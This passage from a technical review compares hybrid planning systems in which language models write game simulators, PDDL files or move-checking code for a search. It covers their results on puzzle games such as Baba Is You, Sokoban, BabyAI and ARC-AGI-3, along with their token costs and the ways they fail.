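This shows that GPT-4o had written more than a list of facts about particular boards. But the transfer went from a game with more rules to one with fewer, so TheoryCoder could win without encountering a rule that its simulator lacked. The prompt had also warned GPT-4o that objects would have different colours in later variations, and advised it to check for parts of an object's name instead of listing the objects it had seen.

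o1 didn't play the 40 levels in this study, so the result can't be compared directly with its score. GPT-4o had done badly on the hardest Baba Is AI levels in the tests by Cloos and colleagues, but it had to read those boards from pictures. TheoryCoder received the coordinates.

### One result for each level

Ahmed and colleagues report only one result for each agent on each level, with no repeated runs or error bars for the wins. Language models can produce a different answer each time, so another run might have changed the result on some levels.

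*From Code to Play* (2024), a benchmark of program search with language models, shows how much the number of trials can matter in Baba Is You. The language model Mistral Large solved five of ten levels, and the number of successful trials on each of those five ranged from one to nine. A single trial could easily have missed the two levels that it solved only once.

o1's retries reduce this risk. If its attempts at a level were independent, an agent with a 40% chance of success on each would lose all six only about 5% of the time. An agent with a 20% chance would lose all six about a quarter of the time, so "lost" doesn't mean that o1 could never win the level. The attempts weren't really independent, either, because each prompt included the results of the earlier failures.

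TheoryCoder's perfect score could also have been partly luck. GPT-4o needed four calls to repair the simulator on level 11 of Baba Is You, and another run might have used up all six. Chance seems much less likely to explain the whole gap in Sokoban and Push Boulders, where TheoryCoder won nine levels and o1 won two. Nine levels are too few to show whether other levels of these games would give a similar gap.

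o1 might also have done better with different settings. Ahmed and colleagues used OpenAI's defaults. A user's post on the company's forum, *Clarification on Reasoning Effort Default in the O1 API*, gives o1's default reasoning effort as medium. If that was the setting here, the experiment didn't test o1 at its highest effort.

### The missing test with code

The most important omission is that Ahmed and colleagues didn't test o1 with the ability to write and run programs. In the control test, o1 could read the transition function but couldn't execute it. They therefore compared o1, which had neither a working simulator nor an outside search, with a hybrid planner that had both. The results can't show how much o1 would have gained from either one alone.

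A simulator alone might not have helped much. *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that agents with an accurate simulator rarely use it well, citing *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026). When a simulator is only a tool, the language model has to decide when to call it, which moves to test and what to do with the results. In TheoryCoder, ordinary software makes these decisions systematically.

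If o1 had been able to run any code, it could also have written the search, as GPT-4o and o4-mini did for the five-pair river-crossing puzzle. A breadth-first search would have been enough to solve several of the Sokoban and Push Boulders levels that o1 lost, if its simulator was correct. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (July 2026) starts from that ability and compares four versions of an agent, all of which can write and run Python.

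## What other ways are there to join a language model to a planner?

In TheoryCoder, GPT-4o writes the rules of a game as code and a search chooses the moves. In other hybrid planners, the language model may translate a puzzle for an existing planner, propose plans for a checker to test, rank moves for a search, or write a program that plays without the model. These designs differ mainly in how much people have to supply for each game and in what happens when the language model makes a mistake.

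### Translating the puzzle

*LLM+P* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) uses GPT-4 to translate between English and PDDL. The method requires a person to write the domain file and one example puzzle, described in English and paired with its PDDL problem file. GPT-4 then writes the problem file for each new puzzle, Fast Downward searches for a plan, and GPT-4 translates the plan back into English.

Liu and colleagues tested LLM+P on 20 tasks from each of seven planning domains. It found correct plans for 97 of the 140 tasks, while GPT-4 found 24 when it was given a worked example and wrote the plans itself. LLM+P solved all 20 cocktail-mixing tasks. When o1-preview, a much stronger model, later tried about ten problems of this kind by itself, it solved none.

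LLM+P solved nothing without the worked example, and even with it, solved none of the floor-painting tasks. Most of its failures came from faulty problem files. In floor painting, for instance, GPT-4 left out which tiles were next to each other, so the translated puzzle had no solution.

An omission like that is noticeable because the planner returns no plan. GPT-5-mini's wrong corridor lengths in SokoBench were harder to notice because the planner still returned one.

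### Writing the simulator

LLM+P needs a person to write down the rules of each game, whereas WorldCoder learns them by playing. In *WorldCoder, a Model-Based LLM Agent* (Tang, Key and Ellis, 2024), a language model writes a Python program that predicts the next state and the reward for any action, and a planner uses that program to search for a plan. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts this with agents in which the language model itself simulates the world. WorldCoder's language model builds the simulation once, and planning in it then requires no further calls to the language model.

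The program has to reproduce everything the agent has seen so far, and it has to be optimistic, meaning that a planner can find some way to earn a reward in it. The optimism condition drives exploration. In the Baba Is You level where goop blocks the way to the flag, a simulator with no way past the goop would fit all the observations but would not be optimistic. The language model would have to guess a rule, such as that a rock destroys goop, and the agent would test the guess by acting on it. TheoryCoder instead found this rule by trying out its operators.

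Tang and colleagues tested WorldCoder on grid worlds and task planning. It needed less experience than deep reinforcement learning and less computation than ReAct-style agents. It could also transfer what it had learned to a new environment by editing its program.

*Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models* (2024) separates learning the simulator from playing the game. The language model receives a description of an environment and a set of recorded moves with their results, then writes, improves and debugs candidate programs for the simulator. GIF-MCTS, a method based on Monte Carlo tree search, decides which program to work on next, dividing its effort between those that have done best so far and those it has hardly tried. According to *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), the search selects the versions that best explain the recorded moves. A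 planner can then use the selected program to look for actions.

A simulator can predict recorded moves well and still be poor for planning. If it wrongly lets the player walk through one wall, the shortest plan a search finds is likely to go through that wall. The speaker in Snorkel AI's *Code World Models and AutoHarness for LLM Agents* makes a related criticism of much of the earlier work, which measured how good the simulators were without testing how well an agent played with them.

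The talk covers a later system for games with several players, chance events and hidden information. According to *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), its language model turns the English rules and records of random play into a Python version of the game that Monte Carlo tree search can use, this time to choose moves. *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues, 2025) reports that the system matched or beat Gemini 2.5 Pro in nine of ten games.

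PoE-World replaces the single program with many small ones. In *PoE-World* (2025), Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues have a language model write separate rules, each covering one regularity, such as how a ball bounces off a paddle. Each rule i gives a probability pᵢ for the next state s′, and the combined prediction is a weighted product:

p(s′) ∝ ∏ pᵢ(s′)^wᵢ

The weights wᵢ come from fitting the rules to observed play. A rule that predicts badly gets a weight near zero, so one bad rule need not make the whole simulator inaccurate. The simulator gives probabilities for possible next states, which suits games with some randomness better than a function that returns a single next state. Piriyakulkij and colleagues tested it with a planner on the Atari games Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. Together, the simulator and planner played efficiently after a few observations, including on levels they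 had not seen.

### Proposing plans and ranking moves

Two other designs use exact rules from the start and rely on the language model to suggest what to do. In LLM-Modulo, which Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University proposed in 2024, the model writes a whole plan and outside checkers test it. If a checker finds a fault, the model gets the error and tries again. Valmeekam and colleagues ran such a loop in October 2024, which brought o1-preview to 98.2% on the larger Blocksworld problems.

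If the checkers are correct, any plan that passes them is correct. But the checkers can't find a plan, so the system still depends on the model to eventually produce a good one. In Sokoban, o1-preview failed more than half of the levels even with the same help.

SimPlan uses the language model only to estimate which legal action looks most promising. Ordinary planning software tracks the board and finds the legal actions. Hirsch, Uziel and Anaby-Tavor (2024) divided the work this way in *What's the Plan?* based on tests of how well seven language models could follow a puzzle. GPT-4 Turbo did best, but it described the board correctly after a series of actions only 69% of the time and picked the one legal action out of four only 71% of the time.

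The search keeps a list of partial plans and always extends the one with the lowest cost. For a partial plan of n actions,

cost = −(1/n) Σ log P(aᵢ | sᵢ₋₁, G)

where P is the probability that the language model gives to action aᵢ in the state before it, for the goal G. Without the division by n, long plans would be at a disadvantage simply because they contain more actions. Suppose one partial plan has ten actions that the model rates at 80% each, and another has two that it rates at 40%. The probabilities multiply to about 11% for the long plan and 16% for the short one, so a plain product would favour the short one. The average favours the long plan, with a cost of 0.22 against 0.92. If the chosen plan later looks worse, the search can return to the other.

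When Liu and colleagues tried Tree of Thoughts, GPT-4 ranked partial plans reasonably well but often failed to determine whether a plan reached the goal, which supports this division of labour.

SimPlan's language model is part of Flan-T5 base, which is far smaller than GPT-4. Hirsch and colleagues trained it on a classical planner's solutions to simple problems, which average 13.5 actions, and then tested it on problems whose solutions average 357 actions.

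| Complex problems solved | Blocksworld | Ferry | Grippers | Depots | Minigrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimPlan | 56% | 100% | 100% | 12% | 86% |
| Best-first search that counts completed goals | 0% | 100% | 96% | 0% | 22% |
| CodeLlama, trained to write whole plans | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 88% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, writing whole plans | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 8% |

Ferry and Grippers involve moving objects between places, and counting completed goals was almost enough to solve them. The language model's guidance made a difference in the other three domains, where the order of the goals is more important. But SimPlan does not outperform classical planning, since a classical planner had already solved every problem in the test and SimPlan's success rate in Blocksworld declined above 20 blocks.

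The model also depended heavily on the outside simulator. When Hirsch and colleagues stopped updating the state the model saw, its average on the complex Blocksworld, Ferry and Minigrid problems fell from 81% to 21%.

### Writing code that controls play

A program can also help a language model without simulating the game. In a chess competition on the website Kaggle, illegal moves accounted for 78% of the losses by Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small Google model. In *AutoHarness*, Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues (2026) had the same model write a Python function that checks whether a move is legal. If the function rejects a move the model proposes, the model receives a warning and tries again.

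The first version of the function is often wrong, so AutoHarness runs it in the game until it makes an illegal move or crashes, and Gemini then rewrites the code using up to five of the failed steps. AutoHarness keeps many versions and selects which to rewrite next by Thompson sampling, a method that usually picks versions with a high share of legal moves but sometimes tries others. The process took an average of 14.5 rounds per game. The final programs allowed no illegal moves in test runs of 145 text games.

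Lou and colleagues then had Gemini 2.5 Flash, with its checker, play against the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro in 16 two-player games. Flash won 56.3% of matches and lost 38.2%. In 16 one-player games, the checker raised Flash's average reward from 0.673 to 0.745, compared with 0.707 for Pro.

Checking legality can't keep a player out of dead ends in a game like Sokoban. Another version of AutoHarness has Gemini write a program that chooses every move, so no language model is used during the game. On the 16 one-player games, these programs averaged 0.870, slightly ahead of GPT-5.2 at its high reasoning setting, which averaged 0.844. GPT-5.2 did better on five of the games, the programs did better on three, and they tied on the other eight.

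Gemini could revise each program up to 256 times using rewards from the same game, which gave the programs a large advantage over GPT-5.2, which had no such training. Lou and colleagues also ran GPT-5.2 at the high setting only five times per game, so the small difference in averages is weak evidence of which agent is better. The difference in running costs is clearer, since the GPT-5.2 tests cost about $640 and the finished programs cost almost nothing to run.

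Lou and colleagues argue that writing a complete simulator is unnecessary when a simple strategy will do. They also acknowledge that two-player games often need a search during play, which requires a simulator. Long puzzles with dead ends seem likely to need a simulator too, unless someone knows a general strategy for them.

### How TheoryCoder-2 writes its own operators

The first TheoryCoder, by Ahmed and colleagues, needed a person to write operators and predicates for every game. TheoryCoder-2, which Ahmed, Irie and colleagues released in February 2026, has GPT-4o write them in four steps:

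1. GPT-4o receives the starting state as a list of objects and coordinates, a short description of the game and any operators it has already written. It writes the smallest PDDL domain and problem files that it thinks will win the level.
2. It writes the Python test for each predicate in the domain file.
3. The agent takes some random actions, and GPT-4o uses the results to write the simulator.
4. The classical planner and the breadth-first search then work as in the first TheoryCoder.

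On a later level, GPT-4o can keep the domain file and write only a new problem file. In BabyAI, for example, the agent first learns an operator for picking up a key and then one for unlocking a door. In the hand-written operators that Ahmed, Irie and colleagues used for comparison, unlocking requires holding the right key, so a planner can work out that the agent must pick up the key first. GPT-4o's operators had similar preconditions and effects.

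This kind of reuse works best if the levels come in a helpful order, so the researchers arranged them in a curriculum. It starts with Labyrinth, a simple maze game, followed by another maze and an easy Sokoban level. It then adds a BabyAI level with a key to pick up, one with a door to unlock, and three layouts of a harder level that requires both skills. A separate curriculum uses five levels of MiniHack, a set of small dungeon games. In the last level, the player must kill a minotaur with a magic wand.

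People still supply more of the agent's knowledge than the word "learns" suggests. The prompt includes three toy examples, one of which has an operator called `placeontopof` that puts a mug on a table. In the first maze, GPT-4o wrote an operator called `moveontop`, which applies the same idea to new objects. For the minotaur level, the description includes instructions to zap, select the wand and shoot, in that order, from about five squares away, so GPT-4o had been given the wand attack before the agent "learned" an operator for it.

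GPT-4o's code can also contain errors that don't affect the result. For example, under the BabyAI description the agent can't stand on an object, but the simulator that Ahmed, Irie and colleagues print lets it walk onto a key. The predicate tests also have weaknesses, as some door encodings led to errors by GPT-4o.

### What TheoryCoder-2 and its rivals spent and lost

Ahmed, Irie and colleagues compared TheoryCoder-2 with their own versions of WorldCoder and LLM+P, and with the reasoning model o4-mini planning alone. Their version of LLM+P appears to have had a harder task than Liu and colleagues' original, because the language model had to construct the planning domain instead of getting it from a human expert.

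| Tokens used | TheoryCoder-2 | o4-mini alone | WorldCoder | LLM+P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labyrinth, Maze and Sokoban | 48,286 | 11,299 | 132,129 | 79,246 |
| BabyAI, single skills (2 levels) | 41,704 | 8,110 | 115,951 | 70,660 |
| BabyAI, combined skills (3 layouts) | 6,943 | 120,724 | 359,905 | 155,596 |
| MiniHack (5 levels) | 24,596 | 17,093 | 70,309 | 137,805 |
| Total as published | 121,529 | 157,206 | 437,719 | 443,307 |
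| Total from adding the 13 tasks | 121,529 | 157,226 | 678,294 | 443,307 |
| BabyAI combined layouts won | 2 of 3 | at most 1 | at most 1 | at most 1 |

The published token total for WorldCoder is too low by exactly the number of tokens it used on the second and third combined BabyAI layouts. With those included, WorldCoder used 5.6 times as many tokens as TheoryCoder-2, rather than the 3.6 times calculated from the published totals. It also used many more tokens than LLM+P, although its published total is slightly lower than LLM+P's. The difference of 20 tokens for o4-mini is too small to matter.

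Every agent won the first five tasks, and o4-mini used the fewest tokens on each of them, as well as on two of the MiniHack levels. These games are simple enough that writing a simulator and operators takes more tokens than planning the moves directly.

Every agent failed the second layout of the combined BabyAI levels, and only TheoryCoder-2 won the other two. WorldCoder also lost the minotaur level. Ahmed, Irie and colleagues report that LLM+P often wrote faulty PDDL in the harder games, which led to invalid plans or none at all.

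*Agentic Large Language Models* describes WorldCoder, an agent that writes simulators, as efficient because it can plan without calling the language model, while *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* warns that writing and refining simulators is often resource-intensive. Both descriptions fit WorldCoder's token use, which was zero on three MiniHack levels, where it could reuse its program, and about 120,000 on each of the combined BabyAI layouts.

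### Where the saving came from

Ahmed, Irie and colleagues also tested TheoryCoder-2 with parts removed. The version that started every task from scratch used 268,241 tokens. About 87% of the increase over the full system came from the three combined BabyAI layouts, which each used about 45,000 tokens instead of about 2,300.

TheoryCoder-2's advantage over o4-mini in token use therefore depends on how many such levels the test includes. Without the layout that every agent failed, o4-mini would have used 107,253 tokens and TheoryCoder-2 119,001. A longer series of levels with keys and doors would have widened TheoryCoder-2's lead, since it had already used most of the tokens it needed for learning. On a single unfamiliar puzzle, though, the reasoning model is likely to use fewer tokens if it can solve the puzzle at all.

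A second version had no planners. The language model thought through the level in broad steps and then wrote out the moves itself. It used 342,113 tokens across all 13 tasks. The published total of 267,180, which is about the same as for starting afresh, leaves out the five MiniHack levels. This version used more tokens than plain o4-mini on every task, so the abstractions saved no tokens without a planner to use them. However, it seems to have run on o4-mini at high reasoning effort, and that difference may explain some of the extra tokens.

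These tests explain the token savings better than they explain the extra wins. Ahmed, Irie and colleagues write that removing the curriculum or the planners made the system less efficient but did not stop it from solving the tasks. They credit its success to the operators, which make planning errors less likely. That is plausible, but both reduced versions still had some form of high-level abstraction, so neither tests the idea directly.

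More reasoning could also narrow the difference. At high effort, o4-mini sometimes won about as many tasks as TheoryCoder-2, but it often took around three minutes to answer on a combined BabyAI layout. The classical planners usually finished within a second.

### The designs side by side

| Design | What the language model writes or learns | What people or other software supply | What supports the plan | What happens if the model is wrong |
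|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM+P | The problem file | The domain file and a worked example | The planner's plan is correct for the two files | The planner finds no plan, or solves the wrong puzzle |
| WorldCoder | A simulator, from its own play | A planner and an environment to explore | The plan works in the simulator | The plan fails in the game, and the model revises the code |
| Code World Models | A simulator, from a description and recorded moves | The records and a planner | The plan works in the simulator | Mistakes that the records don't reveal can mislead the planner |
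| PoE-World | Many small rules, with fitted weights | Observed play and a planner | The rules make the plan likely to work | Bad rules lose weight, but a missing rule can still mislead the planner |
| LLM-Modulo | Complete plans | Checkers with the exact rules | Every accepted plan has passed the checkers | The model tries again and may never succeed |
| SimPlan | A ranking of actions, from solved examples | The exact rules and a search | Every step follows the rules | The search takes longer or runs out of steps |
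| AutoHarness | Code that checks or chooses moves | Feedback from the game | Tests of legality, with no guarantee of winning | The agent can make legal moves that lose |
| TheoryCoder-2 | Operators, predicate tests and a simulator | A description, coordinates, toy examples and a curriculum | The plan works in the simulator and meets the goal as GPT-4o wrote it | A failed prediction can expose a bad simulator, but a bad operator or predicate can send the search after the wrong goal |

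## Where do hybrid planners break down?

TheoryCoder won every level in its comparison with o1, but people had prepared much of each level in advance, and the games had fixed rules, visible boards and stated goals. With less help, or in games that lack some of these features, a hybrid planner can go wrong at any stage, from reading the board to finding the moves.

### Reading the board

TheoryCoder and TheoryCoder-2 receive the name and coordinates of every object as text. Few games outside simple grid worlds offer this. In *One Life to Learn*, Khan, Prasad and colleagues (2025) had to rebuild Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft, to expose its full state as structured text before they could test a program-writing agent on it.

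A language model that reads the board itself can give the planner the wrong puzzle, as GPT-5-mini did in SokoBench when it miscounted the corridors. A misreading could also introduce errors into a correct simulator. If a vision system placed a rock one square off, the predicted and observed boards would differ, and TheoryCoder would prompt GPT-4o to change a correct rule.

The best available remedy is separate software that detects objects. In *LLM-Guided Probabilistic Program Induction for POMDP Model Estimation*, Curtis, Tang and colleagues (2025) used a detector on a robot that searched rooms for an apple. The robot also relied on printed markers to work out its position and on a scan of the empty room, and only the apple's location varied. Ahmed, Irie and colleagues suggest that image-processing models could extract the objects in simple games, but expect complex scenes to need better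 methods for finding and tracking objects.

### A simulator that fits the past but not the next move

Suppose an agent makes ten moves in a crate-pushing game. Eight are steps across open floor, one is into a wall, and one pushes a crate onto an empty square. A language model then writes this simulator:

```python
def step(state, move):
    target = add(state["player"], move)
    if target in state["walls"]:
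        return state
    if target in state["crates"]:
        state["crates"].remove(target)
        state["crates"].append(add(target, move))
    state["player"] = target
    return state
```

The code reproduces all ten moves, but it never checks whether the square behind a crate is free. Suppose the player is in a narrow passage with the exit four squares to the right, and crates fill the first two of those squares. A detour to the exit takes 14 moves. In the simulator, the first crate slides onto the same square as the second, and the player reaches the exit in four moves. In the real game, the player can't push two crates at once, so the first move fails.

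If an error makes an impossible route look open, the search picks that route when it is shorter than the detour. The agent discovers the error when it tries the move, although in a game with lethal squares it could lose the level by doing so. An error that makes a real route look closed is harder to discover because the search never sends the agent that way.

The goop level in Baba Is You had this second problem, and GPT-4o needed four repairs to fix it, one of them irrelevant. The second version of its code made the goop disappear when Baba stepped on it. If that code also let Baba step there, a search could have found a plan that went straight through the goop. Replaying the recorded push of the rock would have exposed all three faulty versions, since none removed both the rock and the goop.

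Such repairs depend partly on luck. In *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors*, Six, Panse and colleagues (2026) sent a language model the same request 50 times, and 36% of the replies contained a fully correct simulator of a block-moving game. At that rate, six independent attempts would include at least one correct program 93% of the time. The agent would still need a test to identify the correct one.

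Checking a simulator by replaying recorded moves, as some agents for ARC-AGI-3 also do, can't expose a missing rule if the rule never takes effect in the recordings. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) measured the effect of a missing rule in a two-player chess variant on a five-by-five board. A player wins by capturing the enemy general, and an added rule gives the win to the player with more pieces if both generals survive 100 moves. GPT-5.4-mini wrote simulators from recordings of 40 random games and a description of the game that left out the added rule.

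Nine simulators from 20 runs reproduced every recorded move, but all nine lacked a rule that had not decided any of the recorded games. A planner using these simulators scored 34.5% against the same planner with the true rules, where an even match would give about 50%. Removing only this rule from a hand-written simulator lowered the score by nine percentage points, so the nine simulators probably had other faults too. Simulators without the rule were still right about at least 98% of the positions the planner visited.

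If the rule decides a random game with probability r, the chance that N random games all miss it is

(1 − r)ᴺ

The rule decided only 2.5% of random games, so a sample of 40 would include no such game 36% of the time. Recording 180 games would reduce that to 1%. But the rule decided about half of the games between competent players. This gap between random and competent play can be far greater in a long puzzle. If a rule matters only after ten correct moves in a row, each chosen from four options, a random player reaches it about once in a million attempts.

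More examples did not fix the chess simulator's missing rule, a tie-break at move 100. Aguilar Martín added 54 real examples of the rule and allowed 12 rounds of correction, but neither GPT-5.4-mini nor a larger model wrote it. When the description stated the rule, GPT-5.4-mini got it right the first time. Each test was a single run. The result also may not apply to most puzzle rules, because the tie-break is harder to infer than a rule that makes a rock and some goop vanish together.

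A better remedy is to test the simulator in the situations that good play reaches. Aguilar Martín built a small game called Beacon in which a faulty program made no errors in a check on 2,000 random games, then lost every game it played. Replacing one of the random games with a game played by a reliable planner exposed four errors. This remedy requires a player that already knows the game well. TheoryCoder gets part of the benefit without such a player by comparing its predictions with the results as it carries out its plans.

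### Storing one box can trap another

With TheoryCoder's Sokoban operator, the search must put one box in a hole and leave no box stuck. In this invented level, P is the player, A and B are boxes, O is a hole that can take both boxes, and # is a wall.

```
#######
#...###
#PB...#
###A###
###O###
#######
```

The quickest way to store A is to move right, right and down. This pushes B into the side passage, where the player can never get behind it to push it back, so the level becomes unwinnable. A five-move route passing above B stores A without touching B, and the player can then store B too.

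If the side passage were one square shorter, the quick route would leave B in a corner. The "boxes stuck" predicate would reject that position, and the search would continue until it found the five-move route. In the level as drawn, B has an open square to its right, so a test that checks only for corners would accept the position.

A perfect test would have to determine whether the player can still win from a given position. That can be as hard as solving the puzzle, the work the subgoals are supposed to reduce.

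TheoryCoder can miss the solution because it commits to the first position in which A is in the hole. The next search has to start from that position and finds no way to store B. Repairing the simulator doesn't help, because the simulator is already correct.

Choosing B as the first subgoal would have worked, because B can't reach the hole until A is out of the way, so the search would have had to move A somewhere safe first. But the two boxes look the same in the PDDL file, so nothing in it leads Fast Downward to choose B first.

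When a stage fails, a planner can backtrack to the previous stage and look for a different final position, or try the subgoals in another order. In the worst case, it has to try so many alternatives that the subgoals save no time. For small levels, the simplest fallback is to search for the whole solution at once, which worked on four of TheoryCoder's five Sokoban levels.

### Predicates that misread a door

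A planner with a correct simulator and sensible operators can still fail if it doesn't detect when an operator has finished. In TheoryCoder-2, GPT-4o writes the Python tests for this. Ahmed, Irie and colleagues originally stored a door's state in its name, as `open_door` or `closed_door`. Some of GPT-4o's tests would have worked only if open doors disappeared from the list of objects, which they did not.

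Suppose such a test counts a door as open only if the list contains no door. If the search opened the door in the simulator, the test would still return false because `open_door` is on the list, and the search would continue even though it had already reached its goal.

The researchers fixed the problem by representing each door as an object with separate true-or-false entries for closed and locked. GPT-4o then consistently wrote correct tests. But a person had to notice the fault and change the format. TheoryCoder-2's repair process rewrites only the simulator, not the predicate tests or operators. Ahmed, Irie and colleagues expect harder or less familiar games to require trial and error for the PDDL files too.

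### When the search takes too long

Even with two levels of planning, TheoryCoder needed 435 seconds for one Push Boulders level, close to its 500-second limit. Running out of time can also mislead the agent, because TheoryCoder treats a failed search as a sign of an error in the simulator. Ahmed and colleagues say this is reasonable if the planner has run long enough. But it is hard to know how long is enough, and an agent that stops searching too early may rewrite correct rules.

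A language model can help by writing code that estimates how promising each position is, so that the search examines the best ones first. Lehrach and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro write several such functions for each game. They had no correct answers to check them against, so they ran a tournament between the functions and kept the winner. The estimates clearly helped in Bargaining, a negotiation game, but not clearly in the other four games with hidden information. None of these games is a long single-player maze, so the benefit for Push Boulders is uncertain.

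### Games with chance

TheoryCoder's simulator returns one next state for each action, so it can't represent a dice roll or a zombie that moves at random. In OneLife, which Khan, Prasad and colleagues tested on Crafter, a language model instead writes many small probabilistic laws, each with a condition and an effect. For example, if a zombie is near the player, it is likely to step closer.

In OneLife, only laws whose conditions are true contribute to a prediction, and each predicts just a few facts, such as a zombie's position. OneLife gives more weight to laws that fit its observations, as Piriyakulkij and colleagues did in PoE-World. But each PoE-World rule predicts the whole next state. Khan, Prasad and colleagues argue that this adds noise in a large world, where most rules are irrelevant to most of what happens.

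OneLife learned from a single episode in which a language model explored the game without being told its rules or given a goal. In the main test, each simulator had to pick the true next state from 7 to 11 candidates, all but one of which broke a rule.

| Method | True next state ranked first |
|---|---|
| OneLife | 18.7% |
| OneLife's laws with PoE-World's weighting method | 10.8% |
| Random guessing | 8.5% |
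| WorldCoder, which assumes no randomness | 0% |

OneLife did best, but it still ranked a wrong state first more than 80% of the time. It did better at comparing plans. Khan, Prasad and colleagues wrote a good plan and a bad one for each of three tasks, averaging about 18 steps, and OneLife's simulator ranked the better plan higher every time. But guessing would get all three right one time in eight, and the system did not have to come up with the plans.

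Researchers disagree about how hard these tests are. *CASSANDRA* (2026), which combines programs with a probabilistic model, says PoE-World and OneLife have not been tested in complex random environments. But Khan, Prasad and colleagues chose Crafter to test OneLife because they considered the game complex.

### Games with hidden information

When the player can't see the whole board, the planner needs a *belief*, which assigns a probability to each possible state. After an action a and an observation o, Bayes' rule changes the belief Q to

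Q′(s′) ∝ O(s′, a, o) Σₛ T(s, a, s′) Q(s)

Here T is the probability of moving from state s to state s′, and O is the probability of observing o in the new state. The simulator therefore has to model what the player sees as well as how the state changes.

Curtis and colleagues gave a language model ten human demonstrations and had it write both parts, along with programs for the starting state and the rewards. Their system, POMDP Coder, matched or beat the other learning methods they tried in small grid worlds. However, it has access to the hidden states after each episode. It also scores a program by how many of the observed outcomes the program allows, so a program that allowed every outcome would get a perfect score. Curtis and colleagues acknowledge that some learned programs were too broad.

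Pinductor, Six and colleagues' system, never has access to the hidden states. It makes many guesses about the current state, runs each one forward through a candidate program, and checks how well the results match the agent's next observation. On an easy version of Minesweeper, it won 67% of games, the same as POMDP Coder. In a game about moving blocks, it won 60% and POMDP Coder won 100%. Part of the difference came from one rule that the demonstrations left unclear, about what the gripper does at the edge of the row.

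Even a planner with the true rules failed on larger Minesweeper boards, where winning takes 30 or 54 safe clicks in a row. Working out the hidden layout and planning that far ahead was too difficult. Pinductor also relies on people for a description of the game, a list of the facts that make up a state, and ten demonstrations chosen to be informative.

The difficulty of a card game for a hybrid planner depends heavily on the rules. Lehrach and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro learn only from what a single player could see. The program it wrote guesses a hidden history, such as which cards were dealt, and replays it to check whether the player would have seen the same things. On new games of Leduc poker, a tiny version of poker, 97% of the guesses passed this check. In gin rummy, which has complicated scoring, fewer than 10% passed even after 500 model calls.

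A check that covers only the moves would miss mistakes about what players see. Aguilar Martín had a language model write a program for a version of tic-tac-toe in which players see only part of the information, using a description that omitted the rule about what they can see. The program predicted every move correctly but was right only 2% of the time about what a player sees. Testing the observations separately can expose such mistakes.

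### Continuous motion and unknown goals

Breadth-first search works through separate states one by one, so it doesn't suit games with smooth motion. Six and colleagues ran early tests on CartPole, in which the player balances a pole on a moving cart, and both Pinductor and POMDP Coder did badly. Some of the programs contained sensible equations of motion, but the right numbers to put in them were hard to find. Ordinary fitting software may be better suited to finding them. Ahmed and colleagues suggest giving agents a physics engine and borrowing planning methods from robotics.

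A planner also needs to know what counts as winning. For TheoryCoder, a person writes the goal in the problem file. TheoryCoder-2 has GPT-4o write the goal, but the game's description may already state it, as in "Kill the minotaur to win." An agent could instead learn the goal from rewards, but many puzzles give no reward until the player wins. Until then, any condition the agent has not yet met could be the goal.

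WorldCoder's optimism condition can help because it requires the language model to guess a goal that the agent can test. Random exploration is a poor substitute. When Curtis and colleagues withheld the demonstrations from POMDP Coder in a game with a locked door, random actions rarely revealed what the key was for. OneLife learned Crafter's rules without a goal, but its developers still had to write a reward function for each task before they could use its simulator to distinguish good plans from bad ones.

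## Do the newest language models still fail at these games?

The best models now win most of these games. Models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic score more than 97% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games on which no model reached 1% in March 2026. In July, two models solved 13 of the 14 levels in the second stage of Baba Is You. Part of the improvement came from better harnesses rather than better models. Smaller and cheaper models still lose many of these games.

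### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs AI benchmarks and competitions, released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes 135 games, each with several levels. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 squares in up to 16 colours and takes one action per turn, and nothing moves while the player thinks. Depending on the game, the actions can include up to five keys, a click on any square and an undo.

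The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. An agent has to discover both the goal and the transition function. The first level is easy and teaches the basic controls. Later levels combine what the player has learned.

Anyone can play the 25 public games. The foundation keeps 55 "semi-private" games for testing companies' models over the internet, and another 55 for its competition. The public games are easier than the others, and developers can study them in advance, so the foundation doesn't accept scores on them as a measure of progress. Its official scores come from the semi-private games.

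Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two finished. It says people can solve 100% of the games in this sense, but many people fail to finish one. Successful attempts took a median of 8.1 minutes. The games are hard mainly because the rules are unknown, and they probably don't need the deep search that an expert Sokoban level does.

### How the score works

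The score, Relative Human Action Efficiency (RHAE), rewards an agent for finishing levels and for using few actions. Only moves in the game count as actions, so an agent can think for as long as it likes. If h is the human baseline for a level and a is the number of actions the agent took, the level score is

S = min(1.15, h/a)²

The baseline is roughly the median number of actions among the people who finished the level. The ratio of the baseline to the agent's actions is squared, so an agent that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%.

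Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the score is

(1·S₁ + 2·S₂ + 3·S₃ + 4·S₄ + 5·S₅) / 15

An agent that beats the baseline can earn extra credit to make up for slow play on other levels. But its score for the game can't exceed the weighted share of levels it finished, so speed never makes up for a lost level. The total is the average over all the games. (The foundation's design rules call for at least six levels per game, but its published formula and examples use five.)

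In this invented example, an agent wins three levels and gets stuck on the fourth.

| Level | Human baseline | Agent's actions | Level score | Weight | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 100% | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 20 | 25 | 64% | 2 | 1.28 |
| 3 | 30 | 60 | 25% | 3 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 30 | stopped at 150 | 0% | 4 | 0 |
| 5 | 50 | not reached | 0% | 5 | 0 |

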